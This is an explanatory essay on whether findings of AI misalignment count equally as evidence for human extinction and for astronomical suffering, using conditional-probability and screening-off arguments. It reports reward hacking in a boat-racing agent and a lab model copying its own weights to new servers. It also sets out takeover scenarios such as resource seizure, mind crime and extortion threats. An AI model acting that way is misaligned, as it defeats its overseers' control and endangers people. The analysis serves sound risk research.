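# Do findings of AI misalignment count equally as evidence for extinction and for astronomical suffering?

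## The two risks and the findings said to bear on both

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that all humans die as a result of advanced AI. Suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future with suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, whether in humans, animals or digital minds (computer programs that can have experiences). Many of the ways either could happen start with misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Researchers have documented many small-scale cases of misalignment, mostly in games and laboratory tests but sometimes in products people use. People who worry about extinction cite these findings as evidence. Some writers hold that the findings are equally good evidence for astronomical suffering, and others doubt it.

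### Extinction and astronomical suffering

The usual definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses mainly on s-risks. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could still influence. Meat production killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to the Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Yet Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already occurred, because an s-risk has to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

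A future does not have to be bad on balance to involve an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They call this an s-risk even though there is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

Much of the literature uses the term "existential risk" instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. If AI systems ruled over surviving humans forever, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Some writers also treat s-risks as a kind of existential risk, while Althaus and Gloor complain that Bostrom's definition lumps together vast suffering and mere extinction. Evidence for "existential risk" may therefore be evidence for extinction, for astronomical suffering, or for neither.

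Extinction ends lives, while astronomical suffering (an "s-risk") requires minds that go on existing in enormous numbers or for a very long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly describes extinction as eliminating experience and an s-risk as filling the future with terrible experience. The suffering minds need not be human, so the two outcomes can occur together. An AI that killed every human and then ran trillions of suffering programs would bring about both. If it killed every human and then covered the galaxy in machinery that feels nothing, the result would be extinction without an s-risk. Humans who survive and prosper could also create an s-risk without extinction by building an economy on suffering digital workers.

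S-risks also depend on assumptions that extinction does not. Someone or something must be able to create minds on a vast scale, probably by settling space. If those minds are digital, computer programs must be able to suffer, which the Center on Long-Term Risk guide acknowledges is controversial in philosophy.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an *incidental* s-risk, an agent causes a lot of suffering as a side effect of efficiently pursuing some other goal, and is either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to use a less efficient method that causes less. For example, an advanced AI might simulate huge numbers of minds to learn about human psychology or predict what its rivals will do, and those minds might suffer. In an *agential* s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose. Two powerful AI systems with opposed goals could come into conflict, and one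 might threaten to create suffering to make the other yield, then carry out the threat, even if neither values suffering for its own sake.

*Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals on many planets suffering from hunger, disease and predators. Baumann finds these less worrying than the other kinds because nobody has observed alien life and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans or AI systems spread wildlife through space, the resulting suffering would count as incidental.

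### Misalignment and the three kinds of finding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This very broad definition covers one of the report's own examples, an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, because no one had intended such output. It would also cover a future system whose goal was to turn the planet into computer chips. Calling a system misaligned therefore means that its goals or behavior differ from what was intended, without specifying how much or in which direction.

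Three kinds of finding carry most of the weight in arguments about extinction, and each has a technical name.

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward, the numerical score that a learning system is built to increase. Hadshar (2023) retells the standard example in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle forever, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing.

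*Goal misgeneralization* happens when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for opening boxes in a world where keys were scarce. It went on skillfully collecting keys in a world where it had far more than it could use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can misgeneralize even when its designers specified exactly what they wanted, because more than one goal fits the training data.

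*Power-seeking* means acquiring or keeping resources, access or freedom from shutdown because these help with many goals. In one laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, a model that had the opportunity copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the model's learned numbers) to new servers. The worry about power-seeking draws on Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with final goals as different as curing cancer and counting grains of sand will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is switched off or has no resources can achieve little.

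Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are ways of ending up with a wrong goal, and power-seeking is something a system might do to achieve one. Hadshar judged the evidence strong for specification gaming and speculative for goal misgeneralization, and in 2023 knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system actually seeking power. Laboratory demonstrations have accumulated since. Uuk and colleagues, who assessed 19 recent studies on eight properties relevant to loss of control, still rate the case as only "weakly plausible", largely because the test settings are artificial. They state explicitly that this rating grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate how likely the danger is. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

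### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is. For example, the chance that a random person has a fever is low, but it is high given that the person has the flu.

The order matters. Nearly everyone who wins the lottery has bought a ticket, but hardly anyone who buys a ticket wins. In the same way, it could be true that most futures with astronomical suffering involve misaligned AI, and also true that misaligned AI very rarely leads to astronomical suffering. People who say that both outcomes "require" misalignment are talking about the chance of misalignment given the outcome. To judge how dangerous misalignment is, we need the chance of the outcome given misalignment. (Buying a ticket does raise your chance of winning, of course, and the argument that the findings support both risks depends on this.)

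Conditional probabilities are useful because they let us break a long story into steps. Hadshar sets out the usual argument for existential risk as a chain:

- Some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk.
- Some of these capable systems develop misaligned goals.
- Some of the misaligned systems seek power in order to achieve their goals.
- Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humans, which is an existential catastrophe.

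Each step has a probability given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. To use made-up numbers, if the first very capable systems have a one-in-two chance of being misaligned, and misaligned systems have a one-in-five chance of taking over, the chance of a takeover by this route is one in ten.

The chain stops at disempowerment. To estimate the risk of extinction, we also need the probability that everyone dies given that AI has taken over. For astronomical suffering, we need the probability that the AI creates or permits suffering on a cosmic scale given that it has taken over. These two probabilities may be far apart, and they need not add up to one, since both outcomes might happen or neither. A boat going round in circles is evidence about the early part of the chain, but much less clearly evidence about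 what an AI would do with a galaxy. Astronomical suffering could also come about without any misalignment, through humans with bad values and obedient machines.

### The dispute

The most common complaint about s-risks is that they are too speculative. Max Daniel says in his 2017 talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* that this was his own first reaction. The objection is that we cannot yet send people to Mars, so there is little reason to worry about suffering across the universe. Some people who raise it still take extinction from AI seriously, and cite specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking as their reasons.

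Daniel's reply starts from a thought experiment that such people already accept. A superintelligent AI whose only goal is making paperclips might kill everyone as a by-product of turning the Earth into paperclips. Suppose it also ran simulations of sentient beings to learn how to make paperclips faster, or built sub-programs whose suffering was useful to it in the way that pain is useful to animals. The result would then be astronomical suffering, with few new assumptions and without the AI being sadistic. Daniel concludes that s-risks are at least "not much more unlikely" than extinction from superintelligent AI. If that is right, it looks inconsistent to treat the findings about misalignment as serious evidence for extinction but dismiss them as evidence for astronomical suffering.

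Althaus and Gloor make a related point about the word "speculative". They concede that any particular story about how an AI might cause vast suffering is unlikely, but argue that only one has to come true, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. This is a fair point, but many of the stories share an assumption, such as that digital minds can suffer, and if that assumption is false, all of those stories fail at once. Having many stories therefore raises the chance that one will come true by less than it seems to.

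Extinction risk is itself contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts as finding human extinction plausible, and others as expecting that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, said her reasons were perhaps 60% theory and 40% examples, though she admitted she was making up the figures. If belief in extinction risk comes mostly from theory, then showing that the experiments bear on both risks would not make belief in astronomical suffering as well founded as belief in extinction. We would also have to ask whether the theory supports both risks equally.

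Three answers have emerged to the question of what the findings support.

One view is that findings of misalignment raise both risks equally, because each finding makes misaligned AI more likely and misaligned AI can lead to either outcome. This fits naturally with Sotala and Gloor's view, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. However, a finding could raise both probabilities in the same proportion even if one of them were tiny.

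Another view is that the findings are mainly evidence of extinction risk, because an AI with a more or less arbitrary goal would have reasons to get humans out of the way but no particular reason to make anything suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide gives this view some support. Although it argues for working on s-risks, it grants that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

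The remaining answer is that astronomical suffering depends less on gross misalignment than on other factors, such as who controls AI, what those people value, or whether an attempt at alignment narrowly fails. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists three sources of large-scale suffering from AI, and only one is uncontrolled, misaligned AI. The others are human misuse and AI that escapes control while faithfully holding the flawed values we gave it.

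## The case that the findings raise both risks equally

Suppose AI can cause extinction or astronomical suffering only if it is misaligned. Then any finding that makes misalignment more likely makes both outcomes more likely by the same factor. If the probability of misalignment doubles, so do the probabilities of extinction and astronomical suffering, even if one is far less likely than the other.

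To return to the lottery, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a friend has bought a ticket. Then you see the friend coming out of the only shop that sells them, and you raise the chance to 40%. Your friend's chances of winning a small prize and of winning the jackpot have both doubled, although the jackpot is still very unlikely. What you saw is therefore evidence for both outcomes.

On this view, if the boat-racing agent that went round in circles makes you think misalignment is more likely, the higher probability applies to every outcome that depends on misalignment, including those you find far-fetched. The argument doesn't require a theory of what a misaligned AI would do with a galaxy, or an estimate of how often misalignment leads to suffering.

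### Sotala and Gloor's comparison of the two risks

The argument so far is about how much the findings change the two probabilities. Sotala and Gloor make the bolder claim that the two risks are comparable in both severity and probability.

Sotala and Gloor base their argument about severity on the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In one survey they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients who answered rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor admit that answers like these are predictions by people who aren't living that way. A civilization could likewise survive in a state worse than extinction. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so even if only a small fraction of a future population were miserable, that fraction could suffer more than everything that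 has ever lived on Earth.

How astronomical suffering compares with extinction depends on the outcome and on your ethics. Sotala and Gloor distinguish a future in which a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly from one in which most of the people who ever live have mostly miserable lives. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept the first future if it came with a much larger number of happy lives, but never the second.

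Like Daniel, Sotala and Gloor suggest that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build workers that suffer because pain is useful. Pain evolved as a way of guiding behavior, so it may be the simplest way to do it. The AI might not bother with pleasure, however. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory on which negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage open-ended behavior like play, which builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks, and wanted to stay in control of them, would have little use for workers who built up resources of their own.

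Sotala and Gloor also discuss suffering inside simulations, which Bostrom calls *mind crime*. An AI might replay the evolution of life on Earth to estimate whether it will meet other civilizations, and so repeat all the animal suffering evolution involved. They list failed alignment as one cause of suffering in both the workers and the simulations, since it leaves an AI that places no value on avoiding suffering. It is much harder to say how often such an AI would produce suffering on a vast scale, because, as they point out, that depends on which computations can suffer. An indifferent AI might accidentally run huge numbers of suffering programs if very simple ones can suffer, but it would run fewer if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model.

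They also respond to several reasons for optimism. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilization able to settle space on a massive scale would also be able to make its members' lives worth living. They reply that being able to do this doesn't mean a civilization will. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry while a third of all food goes to waste, and better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible. Ben West objects that people are "not evil, just lazy". He argues that factory farming exists because it is the cheapest way to make meat, and that it could disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. He may be right about meat, but he acknowledges that the cheapest method will not always be the kind one.

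Carl Shulman's more abstract objection supposes that future civilizations spend some of their resources on computers designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Even a slight preference for pleasure would then leave more pleasure than suffering in the universe. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes suffering less likely to outweigh happiness. But astronomical suffering can still exist alongside an even larger amount of happiness, and somebody might create suffering on purpose to extort those who want to prevent it.

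These arguments make a decent case for taking suffering risks seriously, but they don't show that such risks are as likely as extinction. Sotala and Gloor put no number on either risk, and their standard for probability is only that a risk should have "some reasonable probability". A few plausible routes to astronomical suffering can meet that standard even if their combined probability is far below that of extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide rates the worst suffering risks as far less likely than extinction.

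Sotala and Gloor's paper better supports the claim that the findings raise both risks equally. They expect general work on AI alignment to reduce suffering risks as well as extinction risks, because most humans do not want vast suffering and an aligned AI would act accordingly. If making misalignment less likely lowers both risks, learning that misalignment is more likely than we thought should raise our estimates of both.

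However, the two claims fit together less well than they seem to. Several of the paper's routes to suffering involve no misalignment, such as an AI that faithfully follows instructions to care only about humans. Each such route makes it more plausible that suffering is as likely as extinction, but it also makes the findings less relevant to suffering. A boat going round in circles is no evidence of what people will instruct an obedient AI to do.

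### The update rule

A little algebra shows exactly when the two risks move together. Let *m* be the probability, before some finding, that advanced AI will be misaligned, and let *m′* be the probability after it. For whichever outcome we are interested in, let *a* be its probability if AI is misaligned and *b* its probability if AI is not misaligned. Since the outcome must come about either with misalignment or without it, its total probability before the finding is

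*am* + *b*(1 − *m*)

The left-hand term is the chance that AI is misaligned and the outcome happens. The right-hand term is the chance that AI is not misaligned and the outcome happens.

After the finding, *m* becomes *m′*. The finding could in principle change *a* and *b* as well, because it might tell us something about what misaligned AI does. The argument for equal updates assumes that it doesn't. In the language of probability theory, misalignment *screens off* the finding from the outcome: once we know whether AI is misaligned, the finding tells us nothing more about whether the outcome will happen. The new probability is then *am′* + *b*(1 − *m′*). Dividing it by the old one gives the update factor:

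[*am′* + *b*(1 − *m′*)] / [*am* + *b*(1 − *m*)]

If the outcome requires misalignment, *b* is 0 and the expression simplifies to *am′*/*am*, or *m′*/*m*. This ratio doesn't depend on how rarely misaligned AI leads to suffering, because a small *a* lowers the old and new probabilities by the same factor.

If *a* = *b*, the outcome is equally likely with or without misalignment, so the factor is 1 and evidence about misalignment doesn't change the outcome's probability. If *a* is smaller than *b*, a finding that makes misalignment more likely gives a factor below 1, so the outcome becomes less likely.

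Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding raises the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose also that if AI is misaligned, the probability of extinction is 0.5 and the probability of astronomical suffering is 0.01, and that neither can happen otherwise. The probability of extinction then rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability of astronomical suffering rises from 0.002 to 0.004. Both double, but the absolute increase is fifty times as large for extinction.

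Now allow for a small chance of astronomical suffering without misalignment, and set *b* at 0.002. Before the finding, misaligned AI contributes 0.002 to the probability of suffering and other AI contributes 0.0016, for a total of 0.0036. Afterwards the contributions are 0.004 and 0.0012, for a total of 0.0052. The factor has dropped from 2 to 1.44. Larger values of *b* reduce it further:

| Outcome | *a* | *b* | Before | After | Update factor |
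|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Suffering | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Suffering | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0036 | 0.0052 | 1.44 |
| Suffering | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| Suffering | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.89 |

The effect depends on the size of *b* relative to *a*. A chance of 0.002 is negligible next to extinction's 0.5, but it is a fifth of suffering's 0.01 and removes more than half of the increase. Even unlikely other causes can therefore greatly reduce the increase for an outcome that rarely follows from misalignment.

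The same comparison shows that the argument can hold even if *b* is above zero for both outcomes. People might use an obedient AI to design a weapon that kills everyone, so extinction may not require misalignment either. If *b* were a fifth of *a* for extinction as well, the factor for extinction would also be 1.44, and the two risks would still rise equally. But nobody has given a reason to expect the ratio of *b* to *a* to be the same for both outcomes, and if it isn't, the two risks rise by different factors.

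### How far a finding can move anyone

No probability can exceed 1, so *m′*/*m* cannot exceed 1/*m*. Someone who already puts the probability of misalignment at 0.8 can raise it by a factor of at most 1.25, even if a future experiment settled the matter. With *a* at 0.01, that person's probability of astronomical suffering would rise from 0.008 to at most 0.010. Any remaining disagreement with someone who expects a lot of suffering would be about *a* or *b*.

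The same finding should raise a skeptic's estimate by a larger factor than the estimate of someone who was already worried. By Bayes' theorem, a finding that takes someone from 0.2 to 0.4 must be about 2.7 times as likely if advanced AI will be misaligned as it is otherwise. That finding should take someone who started at 0.8 to about 0.91, a factor of 1.14, and someone who started at 0.01 to about 0.026, a factor of 2.6. Each person should apply their own factor equally to extinction and to suffering if *b* is 0 for both.

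A finding shouldn't change anyone's estimate of *m* if we would expect to see it whether or not future systems turn out to be misaligned. Perhaps today's crude systems would exploit badly written game scores in either case. If so, the boat is only weak evidence about *m*, and it would be a mistake to double the estimated risk of either extinction or suffering because of it.

When *b* is above zero but smaller than *a*, the factor has a second ceiling of *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.002 for suffering, a finding that raises the probability of misalignment a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, raises the probability of suffering by a factor of only 1.39, because almost all of that probability came from other causes before the finding.

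In *Dwindling Confirmation*, the philosophers William Roche and Tomoji Shogenji prove that in a chain of support like this one, if the middle link screens off the evidence from the last link, the evidence never supports the last link more than the middle one. It supports the last link strictly less unless some link in the chain entails a neighboring one. Here the middle link is misalignment and the last is suffering. If suffering requires misalignment, then suffering entails misalignment, and the factor of 2 can pass down the chain undiminished. Otherwise some of it is lost, and the loss can be very large. In one case Roche and Shogenji describe, the evidence makes the middle link about 100,000 times as likely, and the middle link does the same for the last link, yet the evidence makes the last link only about 1% more likely.

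They also list thirteen ways of measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and not all of them give extinction and suffering equal support in the worked example. The update factor, which is on the list, is 2 for both. The difference between the new probability and the old one is also on the list, and it is fifty times as large for extinction. The factor is the right measure for checking whether someone is treating the evidence consistently. When deciding which risk to work on, the difference matters more, along with how bad each outcome would be and how much anyone can do about it.

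### Why a shared requirement is not enough

A simpler version of the argument would be invalid. Even if the finding is evidence for misalignment, and astronomical suffering requires misalignment, it does not follow that the finding is evidence for astronomical suffering.

The argument relies on what the philosopher Carl Hempel called the *converse consequence condition*, which holds that if evidence supports a statement, it also supports any hypothesis that entails the statement. Hempel was studying confirmation, the way evidence supports hypotheses without proving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), he required any theory of confirmation to meet two other conditions. Evidence must support any statement it entails, and evidence that supports a hypothesis must also support whatever the hypothesis entails.

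Roche explains in *Explanation, confirmation, and Hempel's paradox* that adding the converse consequence condition to these two has unacceptable results. One example starts with the observation that a boat went round in circles.

1. The observation entails itself, so it supports itself.
2. "The boat went round in circles and the Moon is made of cheese" entails the observation. By the converse consequence condition, the observation supports this combined statement.
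3. The combined statement entails that the Moon is made of cheese, so the observation supports that too.

By the same steps, any evidence would support any hypothesis whatever.

A deck of cards provides a counterexample to the converse consequence condition. Someone draws a card, and you learn that it is a heart. The probability that it is red rises from 1/2 to 1. Every diamond is red, so the condition implies that the card is now more likely to be a diamond, but the probability of that has fallen from 1/4 to 0.

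An experiment might show that advanced systems tend to seize control of their own reward signal and then do nothing else. This would make misalignment more likely, but it might make astronomical suffering less likely, because it would also suggest that misaligned systems have no reason to create any minds.

Now suppose that you don't see the card, but a fairly reliable witness tells you it is red, and this raises the probability of red from 50% to 90%. The probability of a diamond rises from 25% to 45%, and that of the Jack of Diamonds from about 1.9% to about 3.5%. All three rise by a factor of 1.8, including the very unlikely one. The witness told you only about the color, so once you know the color, the testimony adds nothing about the suit. Color therefore screens off the testimony from the suit. It would not screen off learning that the card is a heart, because that gives you information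 about the suit even if you already know the card is red.

Shogenji proved in 2003 that screening off is enough to make the inference valid. If evidence supports a middle claim, the middle claim supports a final one, and the middle claim screens off the evidence from the final one, then the evidence supports the final claim. Roche sets out the proof in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, and it uses the same division into cases as the update rule. In the notation above, the finding changes the outcome's probability by (*a* − *b*)(*m′* − *m*), which is positive whenever misalignment makes the outcome more likely and the finding makes misalignment more likely. In *Screening off generalized*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) trace the idea to a 1983 proof about causes by Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, and suspect that Hans Reichenbach may have known of it even earlier.

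Roche also showed that the evidence can support the final claim without perfect screening off, as long as the finding does not lower *a* or *b*. When suffering requires misalignment, *b* stays at 0 whatever we find, so only *a* matters. This weak condition guarantees only that the finding supports suffering to some degree. For the two risks to rise *equally*, the finding has to change *a* by the same proportion for both, or leave it unchanged. If a finding doubles the probability of misalignment but halves the chance that a misaligned AI causes suffering, the probability of suffering stays the same, while the probability of extinction may still double.

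Screening off can fail in the other direction too. In an example from Shogenji, which Roche retells, living in India makes the Dalai Lama more likely to speak Hindi, and he tells you in Hindi that he lives in India. Even if you already know where he lives, his testimony is still evidence that he speaks Hindi. Transcripts of a misbehaving model may likewise contain evidence about what kind of misaligned system it is, such as whether it is indifferent or hostile to people. And when a company releases a product that misbehaves, the release is evidence about how careful the company is, which matters even if its later systems do exactly what it intends.

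### What the argument establishes

The argument for equal updates therefore rests on two assumptions:

- Astronomical suffering requires misaligned AI, just as extinction from AI does.
- The findings bear on both outcomes only by changing the probability of misalignment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk guide counts against the first assumption. It accepts that an unaligned AI might run many suffering computations or start destructive conflicts, but concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks, partly because malevolent people could use an AI that obeys them. The second assumption is more plausible for a bare report that a system pursued the wrong goal than for a detailed account of which goal it pursued and how. The bare report is much like the witness who mentions only the color, while the detailed account is more like a glimpse of the suit.

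It is also hard to define "misaligned" in a way that makes both assumptions safe. If the word covers every AI with an unintended goal, it includes systems that come close to human values and go badly wrong, so fewer routes to suffering fall outside the definition. But it then covers such a wide range of systems that a finding will probably be evidence about which of them to expect. If the word covers only AI whose goals have nothing to do with ours, findings can show less about the kind of misalignment, but more of the routes to suffering fall outside the definition.

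If both assumptions hold, anyone who raises the probability of misalignment when thinking about extinction must use the same raised probability when thinking about suffering. It is inconsistent to treat a laboratory result as alarming in one case and as science fiction in the other. But someone can consistently think that suffering is fifty times less likely than extinction, or fifty thousand times, and still think so after every new finding, because with *b* at 0 for both outcomes, the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every value of *m*. To argue that the two risks are comparable in size, we would need evidence about what misaligned AI goes on to do, and the second assumption implies that the findings contain none.

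## The case that the findings mainly raise extinction risk

People who treat the findings as evidence mainly about extinction usually think that an AI with the wrong goal would kill everyone more or less by default, while vast suffering would require further conditions that most goals give an AI no reason to bring about. If misaligned AI therefore almost never causes astronomical suffering, doubling the probability of misalignment adds very little to the risk of such suffering.

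### From an arbitrary goal to extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans to get around obstacles. It takes pieces because that helps it win, without hating them. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, difficult projects to be similar, because unexpected obstacles keep disrupting plans and only a persistent system finishes.

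The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but they have no method for giving it a particular goal. It will probably end up with some stand-in for what they wanted, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which used to be a good guide to nutrition.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, more materials and more control over what happens.
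3. Humans use energy and materials, and they can interfere.
4. An AI far more capable than humans could get them out of the way.

MIRI describes three ways a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. It might take the things people need to live, such as sunlight, water and air, and use them for other purposes. It might remove humans as competitors, since people who built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or it might kill everyone as a side effect of construction. Self-copying machinery could multiply so fast that its heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

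For the last step, MIRI suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although experiments would slow them down.

The argument doesn't depend on what the AI's goal is. MIRI thinks trying to guess the goal would be hopeless, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy slapstick. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

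One hopeful reply is that an AI might keep humans around as trading partners, since Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that this stops working when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. It gives the example of horses, which people did not keep as trading partners after the car arrived. Surplus horses were made into glue. MIRI's answer seems right as far as it goes. A field that feeds a family could hold solar panels instead, and to keep the field, the family would have to produce something worth more to the AI than the electricity.

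A commenter on *The problem*, the version MIRI posted to the forum LessWrong, objected that the case relies on AI becoming vastly superhuman very fast. With several years to work on near-human systems, people would have more chances to catch a wrong goal. But that would make misalignment less likely, reducing both risks without much changing how they compare.

The argument also applies to animals. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* concludes that an AI indifferent to sentient life in general would destroy all the sentient life that came from Earth. That would end factory farming, as well as hunger and disease among wild animals. So the standard story of extinction by AI removes all the suffering that we currently know about, and it leads to astronomical suffering only if the AI creates new minds.

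### Why suffering looks like a narrow target

Astronomical suffering would require an enormous number of new minds that can suffer, and something that keeps them in existence and in bad states rather than contented or blank ones. MIRI's argument does not establish any of these conditions.

Hardly any of the ways to arrange matter produce a mind. A galaxy of paperclips or solar panels, for example, contains no suffering. If an AI's goal is more or less arbitrary, the world it aims for will almost certainly have no suffering minds in it. MIRI uses much the same observation to argue that AI would cause extinction, since human bodies need very particular conditions and most of the worlds an AI might aim for are incompatible with human life. Suffering minds need particular conditions too, so a random goal is unlikely to produce either a very good future or astronomical suffering.

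Very good futures and futures of vast suffering are both a tiny fraction of possible futures, but billions of people would like to bring about a very good one, while almost nobody is trying to cause vast suffering.

This is a good argument about what an AI would pursue for its own sake, but a much weaker one about what it would build. How rare something is among possible worlds is a poor guide to how likely it is once somebody has a use for it. Hardly any arrangements of matter are computers, yet an AI with nearly any goal would build a great many of them because they are useful.

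An outcome that depends on four conditions can still have a non-negligible chance of happening. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be one in sixteen. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that ran its economy on suffering workers would have reason to keep them working and to have many of them.

### The 200-bit calculation

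A poster on an online forum tried to calculate how narrow the target is. The calculation uses a *simplicity prior*, which gives every possibility a starting probability that halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a possibility that takes 200 bits to describe is as probable as one exact sequence of 200 coin flips, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The poster guesses that a future in which an AI simulates sentient minds would take more than 200 bits to describe, which gives it a prior below 10⁻⁶⁰.

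A probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ can offset even astronomical stakes. Bostrom has estimated that the far future could hold 10⁵⁸ centuries of simulated human life. At that probability, the expected amount is one year.

The result is extremely sensitive to the guess of 200 bits. With 100 bits, the prior would be about 10³⁰ times as large, and the expected amount would be astronomical again. The poster thinks 200 is probably too low, and a higher number would make the prior even smaller. But the number of bits a goal needs depends on the language used to describe it. In ordinary computer text, at eight bits per character, "maximize human suffering" takes 192 bits and "make as many paperclips as possible" takes 280. By that measure, the paperclip goal is less likely by a factor of about 10²⁶.

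That conclusion is also unjustified, because the comparison works only if the language already has a word for suffering, as English does. A language with no concepts beyond basic physics would need far more than 200 bits to specify either goal. The paperclip maximizer would then also have a prior below 10⁻⁶⁰, as would nearly every other goal that anyone has worried about. Since an AI with goals must have some goal, we can't conclude anything from these tiny priors until we compare them and add up those for all the goals of each kind.

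The calculation also assumes that goals are drawn at random, with simpler ones more likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human tasks, so the systems already represent people and their feelings. A goal that refers to people may therefore need only a few extra bits. The evidence on goal misgeneralization bears on how arbitrary the learned goals are.

Another problem is that a simple goal can have complicated results. The known laws of physics fit on a page and contain no description of animals, but they produced animals that suffer. Similarly, if an AI with a simple goal would find it useful to simulate minds, the simulations are at least as probable as the goal, however many bits it would take to describe them. The poster considers this and replies that speculative reasoning about useful simulations can raise a very low prior only slightly. That reply is mistaken, because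 the low prior came from assuming that somebody has to specify the simulations separately.

### Indifferent goals and opposed goals

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give a more careful version of the narrow-target argument, without counting bits. They compare the preferences of whoever controls the future with the preferences we would have after careful reflection. The two could be *parallel*, so that future agents value what we value; *orthogonal*, so that they and we are each indifferent to what the other values; or *anti-parallel*, so that they value exactly what we find bad.

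Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an AI's preferences are much more likely to be orthogonal to ours than anti-parallel, because there are far more ways to differ from our preferences than to be their exact opposite. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing life. Most agents would therefore spend most of their resources on something other than suffering.

Whether an AI aims to cause suffering affects the amount of suffering as well as its probability. Minds designed to suffer could produce far more suffering per unit of energy than minds designed for work. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that goes to conscious experience, and only a small part of our experience is very intense. An AI that aimed to cause suffering could cut out most of this waste, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

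However, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the expected disvalue in the future plausibly comes from agents that are indifferent or malicious. Their example of harm from indifference is factory farming. They expect a misaligned AI to settle space, and point out that it might create many digital minds as tools and ignore how those minds feel.

### Suffering as a means to something else

So a defense of the narrow-target argument needs to address the possibility that suffering would be useful. The three main suggestions for how it could be useful are detailed simulations, experiments on minds, and worker programs.

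**Simulations.** *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the basic example of mind crime, in which an AI simulates humans to study their psychology and then quickly destroys them. Suppose an AI wants to predict how a general will respond to an ultimatum. A crude model of the general might not be conscious, but one that tracked the general's memories, fears and plans in enough detail might actually feel what it predicts the general would feel. The AI could run thousands of versions, each with a different ultimatum, so simulated people could far outnumber real ones.

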